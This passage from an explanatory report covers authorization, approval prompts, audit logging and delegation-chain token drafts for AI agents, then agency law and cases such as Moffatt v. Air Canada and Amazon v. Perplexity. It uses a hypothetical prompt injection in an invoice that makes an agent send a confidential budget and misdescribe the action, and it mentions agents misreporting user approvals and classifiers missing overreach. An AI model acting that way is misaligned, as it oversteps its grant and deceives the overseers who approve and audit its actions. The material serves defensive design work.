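and the agent's effective authority becomes U ∩ G ∩ T′ ∩ O. Her approval changes only T, so it can add the HR files but not the vendor database, which she has no right to read.

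Her click has to become a grant from the authorization server. For this, Kasselman and colleagues suggest a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks the authorization server for access to the staffing file on Alice's behalf.
2. The server contacts Alice separately, for example with a notification in an authenticator app on her phone.
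3. She approves or refuses there, so the agent never handles her login details.
4. If she approves, the server issues a token for the file. If she refuses, the agent gets nothing.

An agent that misreports Alice's answer gains nothing from this process, because the server heard from her directly.

The draft says that CIBA doesn't fit mid-execution approvals well. The client has to start the process, but the need for approval may arise elsewhere. For example, an accounting service might begin an export and then find that it includes salaries. The service isn't the client, so it would have to stop, return an error and rely on the agent to request approval and try again. The draft says that this may need further specification work.

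A new token can also permit more than Alice approved, for example if she agrees to one email and the server issues a general scope for sending mail. *Bounded Agents* ties each single-use approval to a hash of the exact action, target and arguments. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design, SUDP, in which a separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved.

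None of this helps if Alice approves requests without reading them. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who says yes that often has little reason to expect the next request to be different. Replacing the person with a model is also risky. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far.

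Progent's results suggest that its security depends on the reviewer. In its tests, 1.0% of attacks succeeded when the system approved every proposed expansion automatically, as a careless user might, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion and removed the inappropriate ones. The difference is small because the rules had already stopped most attacks. An attacker who targeted the approval step could succeed more often against a careless user.

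Only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval, which leaves more time to review each one. The gateway should write the approval prompt from the actual call, for example "Send hr-staffing.xlsx to cfo@company.example", because a model misled by an invoice may describe the same action as a routine step in the report.

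## Tracing an action back to a person or organisation

Suppose the chief financial officer opens the quarterly report and finds next year's budget attached to it. An investigator will want to know which process sent the message, whom it was working for, and who is accountable for the mistake. A log can identify the process and the user if the agent's credential distinguishes them. Accountability depends on company rules, contracts and law, so a log alone can't establish it.

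### The same message in three logs

The mail server's entry depends on the credential that the report agent used:

```
With Alice's login:
10:20:04  user=alice        action=send_mail  to=cfo@company.example

With a shared service account:
10:20:04  user=svc-finance  action=send_mail  to=cfo@company.example

With a delegation token:
10:20:04  user=alice  actor=report-agent  action=send_mail  to=cfo@company.example
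```

| | Alice's login | Shared service account | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which process acted? | Unknown, and Alice may have sent it herself | Any program that uses the account | The report agent |
| For whom? | Apparently Alice | Unknown | Alice |
| Who is answerable? | Suspicion falls on Alice, perhaps wrongly | The account's owner, if the company recorded one | Not in the log, but the company knows to ask Alice and the team that runs the agent |

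The delegation token gives the best evidence, but its entry doesn't show which running copy of the agent sent the message, and it doesn't list the attachment. To find out how the budget got there, the investigator needs a record of the exact call and of the text that led to it.

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. In a review of 89 sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

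### What an audit record should contain

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues sets a minimum for audit records. For the message to the chief financial officer, the record might look like this:

| Required information | Example |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent | `spiffe://company.example/finance/report-agent` |
| User or system it is acting for, if any | Alice |
| Resource or tool | Mail server |
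| Requested action and the decision | Send mail, permitted |
| Time, and an identifier for the transaction or request | 10:20:04, request 7f31 |
| Security checks or risk level that influenced the decision | Program unmodified |
| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None |

The records must also be durable and tamper-evident. The draft does not specify a method, but a common one is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks all the later links. Someone who controls the whole log can still recompute every hash, so an outside party should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

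The minimum covers the current agent and the user but none of the agents in between. If the checking subagent reads the ledger, its record names the checker and Alice. The investigator can find the report agent only if both agents' records share a transaction identifier. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain but don't require it.

A log entry of "Send mail, permitted" would also satisfy the draft, even though it omits the recipient, the attachment and the source of the instruction. A company that wants to detect prompt injection has to record those too. But a log that contains prompts and documents gives attackers another place to steal them from. For a similar reason, Kasselman and colleagues repeat the standard advice to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself.

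### The delegation_chain claim

The nested `act` claim in an ordinary delegation token lists the actors, but only the authorization server vouches for the list. Liu and colleagues propose a second claim, `delegation_chain`, with a signed record of each delegation from one agent to another. When the report agent delegates to the checker, the checker's token might include this:

```
"delegation_chain": [{
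  "delegator_id": "spiffe://company.example/finance/report-agent",
  "delegatee_id": "spiffe://company.example/finance/checker",
  "delegation_timestamp": 1796465700,
  "scope": "finance.read",
  "operation_summary": "Check the quarterly totals",
  "root_evidence_ref": "consent-4821",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..."
}]
```

The authorization server must sign every record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. With both signatures, a compromised server can't invent a delegation by the report agent, because it doesn't have the agent's key. The report agent's operator also can't plausibly deny that the agent's key signed the record. The server also signs the whole token, so the checker can't remove an earlier delegation.

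Alice signs nothing, and the chain starts with the report agent. The reference `root_evidence_ref` points to a record of her original consent. Liu and colleagues let companies omit it if the companies keep no structured evidence of consent, and the investigator then has to find her approval elsewhere.

The first version of the draft, from June 2026, has an error in its check for gaps. The records run from newest to oldest, so the recipient in an older record should be the delegator in the next newer one. The check instead compares the older record's delegator with the newer record's recipient. A file store that used this check would reject the draft's own example of two delegations.

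The signatures cover the two agents, the time, the scope and the other details of the delegation, but not the user or the previous record. A compromised authorization server could therefore copy a genuine, doubly signed record from Alice's token into one issued for Bob. Only the reference to the original consent would reveal the mismatch, and that reference is optional. Including the user and a hash of the previous record in the signed data would fix this.

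When a chain crosses company boundaries, each record may keep the signature of the server that issued it, or the receiving company's server may sign all the earlier records again. An investigator should prefer the original signatures, because new ones show only that the receiving company accepted the history.

Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token. A chain of five can therefore take up more than half of the 8 KB that many proxies allow for request headers. Liu and colleagues suggest the token could instead carry a link to a chain stored at the authorization server. The draft expires on 8 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

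### Actor chains that hide some of the actors

A complete chain can reveal more than each service needs to know. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, give the example of a bank payment that passes through sanctions screening, fraud scoring and several other controls. Each service only has to know which one called it, and showing them all the full list would expose the bank's internal controls. Their draft therefore has three levels of disclosure. When the checker reads the ledger for the report agent, the file store would learn the following:

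| Disclosure | Actors shown to the file store |
|---|---|
| Full | The report agent and the checker |
| Subset | Whichever of them the authorization server selects, possibly neither |
| Actor only | The checker |

Each level comes in a "declared" and a "verified" form, which makes six versions in all. In the declared form, everyone relies on the authorization server's account of the chain. The verified form adds evidence from the agents:

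1. The checker signs a proof that identifies the workflow, the actors it can see, the earlier state of the chain and the service it wants to call.
2. The authorization server checks the proof and combines it with the earlier state. In outline, if pₙ is the new proof and H a hash function, the new state is cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, H(pₙ)).
3. The server signs the new state and puts it in the checker's token.

Altering or removing an earlier proof changes every later state, so an auditor who has the proofs can detect the change. The states contain no readable information about the hidden actors, but they commit the server to one version of the history.

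Hiding actors weakens the evidence about them. An agent signs only the part of the chain it can see, so its signature can't confirm a hidden part if the authorization server is dishonest. The hiding is also incomplete, because the authorization server can always see the actors, and each workflow keeps one identifier throughout, so services that compare their tokens can tell that they handled parts of the same job.

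An agent joins the chain only when it gets a token to call something else, so the chain omits some contributions. If the report agent sends the checker a draft and the checker comments on it without opening any files, the chain has no entry for the checker, even if bad advice from the checker caused the error. The recipient of a request can optionally sign an acknowledgment that it accepted responsibility for the request.

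An investigator can use the proofs only if somebody keeps them and the old public keys needed to check them. If the report agent starts several checkers, their tokens form separate branches, and the investigator has to reconstruct the whole tree from the authorization server's records.

The proposal is changing quickly. The March version, which Prasad and colleagues wrote for the IETF's SPICE working group on digital credentials, had five forms and required tokens that work only with the holder's key. The June version, aimed at the OAuth group, lets each deployment decide whether to require such tokens. Without them, the chain can attribute a thief's actions to the checker whose token was stolen. The June version expires on 17 December unless Prasad and colleagues renew it.

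The IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026) describes signed receipts that show which server added each actor, whereas a companion IETF draft has each actor sign its own participation and the target it authorized.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a single authorization server usually needs none of this if no outsider has to verify who acted. Alice's company probably fits that description as long as its agents stay within its own systems, and good logs would serve it better than a new token format. Signed chains become more useful when the company and the accounting service might later disagree about who requested what.

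### What a signature proves

Suppose an instruction hidden in an invoice made the report agent attach the budget. Every signature would still be valid:

- The authorization server's signature shows that the server recorded the delegation.
- The agent's signature shows that software with access to the agent's key asked for it.
- A record of consent shows that someone logged in as Alice approved the request on the screen.

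None of this shows that Alice wanted the budget sent. The summary in a delegation record doesn't help much either, because the misled agent supplies it. To work out what Alice intended, the investigator has to compare her original request with the approval prompt, the exact call and the origin of the text that led to it.

People or models have to interpret the logs to trace an action, and an early test suggests that models did this poorly. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. When language models read the logs, the best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

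The models in that test, including OpenAI's o1, are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The test also concerned who made a mistake, not whose authority an agent used. An authenticated log can show the latter without any interpretation. But in the budget case, the company also needs to know which step went wrong, and signatures on the delegations don't help with that.

### Agents and subagents in law

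In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes the US rules. Courts often follow it, although it isn't itself law.

An agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act. Apparent authority depends on whether an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised, based on the principal's words or conduct. If Alice's employer lets her approve payments of up to €10,000, she has actual authority to approve one of €4,000. If the employer then lowers the limit to €1,000 and tells only Alice, she loses that authority. A supplier who has dealt with her for years may still reasonably rely on her approval, and the company may have to honour it.

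The report agent itself has neither kind of authority. Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship between persons, and "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A program that malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw has the same legal consequences for its user as any other faulty instrument. The test for actual authority would also be awkward to apply to a model, because a court would have to decide what the model reasonably believed Alice wanted after it read a malicious invoice.

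The Restatement's meaning of "subagent" also differs from the technical one. Suppose Alice's company hires an accounting firm to prepare the report, and the firm appoints a freelancer to check the figures. The freelancer is a subagent, and the firm is responsible to the company for the freelancer's conduct. The firm also needs the company's authority to make the appointment. If the company instead authorizes the firm to recruit a checker to work directly for the company, the checker is a coagent, meaning another agent of the same principal. Appointing a coagent doesn't by itself make the firm responsible for them in the same way.

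Alice's checking subagent is a program, not a legal person, so it can't legally be anyone's agent. It and the report agent are instruments of whoever uses them, normally her employer. If another company supplies the checker, that company is a legal person and can be someone's agent. The contracts determine whether it answers to the firm that engaged it or directly to Alice's employer. A delegation chain that names only the two programs isn't enough to determine this, though it can show which organisation issued each program's identity.

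### Contracts and promises made by software

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, people can agree to contracts through software even though the software can't be a legal agent. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review. Despite the name, the program is a tool under this law too.

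Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms resulted. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine." So if the report agent orders accounting software from a supplier's sales agent, the company can't escape the contract merely because nobody read it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. This can be shown in any way, including with evidence of how well a security procedure worked. A reliable delegation log could be such evidence.

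UETA gives individuals some protection against mistakes, but it covers few mistakes by their own agents. Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also act promptly and must not have benefited. The section can cover a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into an automated shop. If the shopper's own AI agent orders 100, the section doesn't clearly apply, because the shopper made no error in dealing with the shop.

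*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, concerned a false statement by the airline's website chatbot. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares, and it replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline didn't allow applications after travel, as stated on another page of its website.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part less than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

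The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is still persuasive for an agent that a company presents to the public as its own. The case is less helpful when several companies supply parts of the agent, because nobody disputed that the chatbot was on Air Canada's website.

### Governing AI agents through agency law

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agency law is useful even though software isn't legally an agent. People have long had to entrust work to others who know more than they do, use their own discretion and may serve someone else's interests. Kolt finds the same difficulties with AI agents, and adds the problem of agents delegating to subagents.

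Kolt also argues that the usual remedies work less well on AI agents. An employer can reward a human agent, watch their work, or dismiss and sue them. An AI agent doesn't respond to pay or lawsuits as a person does, its decisions may be hard to interpret, and it can act too quickly and too often for someone to supervise each action. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure based on three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Audit records and agent identities would help with visibility, but companies would need a reason to keep and share them.

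In *Responsible AI Agents*, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl (2025) respond to scholars who call for regulation before agents cause serious harm. They are less worried, arguing that the ways programs already interact can restrain AI agents, perhaps better than rules restrain human agents. For example, a payment service can refuse a request, whereas an employer often learns of an employee's misconduct afterwards. They also argue that people should remain responsible for what AI agents do and that the agents should not become legal persons.

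This objection is strongest where a service checks every action, as the file store does in Alice's case, and weaker where the agent uses valid permission badly, because the action then passes the check. Desai and Riedl's view also depends on developers using the available controls, and popular agent frameworks leave most of them off by default.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose judging AI programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care, because the programs don't have intentions as humans do. They would hold the people who design, deploy and use the programs responsible. A court would then ask whether the company took reasonable care when it gave the report agent access to the budget, and wouldn't need to decide what the model believed. This seems easier to apply than the test for actual authority, and audit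 records could supply much of the evidence.

### When the site refuses the agent

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission is enough when a website's owner refuses to let the user's agent in. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

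The district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit vacated it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either law because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

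This was disputable because Perplexity's servers help choose each step, but the requests to Amazon come from the user's computer. According to the court's account, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

The Ninth Circuit did not treat the AI assistant as the party that gained access because the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Restatement also treats programs as instruments. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents.

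The Ninth Circuit had earlier reached the opposite result in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Users had let a company into their Facebook accounts, and the court held that their permission wasn't enough after Facebook had told the company to stop. The judges in the Amazon case distinguished that decision without overruling it. An agent that connects to a site from its developer's own servers could still be closer to Power Ventures than to Perplexity. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, warns that a provider that does more for its users may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become legally responsible.

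The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" under the computer-access laws and the facts before it, so the ruling doesn't establish that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. The risk may therefore shift from the agent's developer to the customer, who agreed to those terms.

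Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling may not protect Perplexity if Amazon can prove different facts, because the court decided only on the record it had.

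Amazon has also begun to enforce its terms directly. On 20 September, it started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without having access to them.

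This dispute gives developers a reason not to adopt the identities and delegation tokens that make agents traceable. If Alice's report agent identifies itself to the accounting service, the service can log the agent's actions accurately, but it can also block all agents. An agent that works through Alice's browser session is harder to block, and the service's log will show only Alice.
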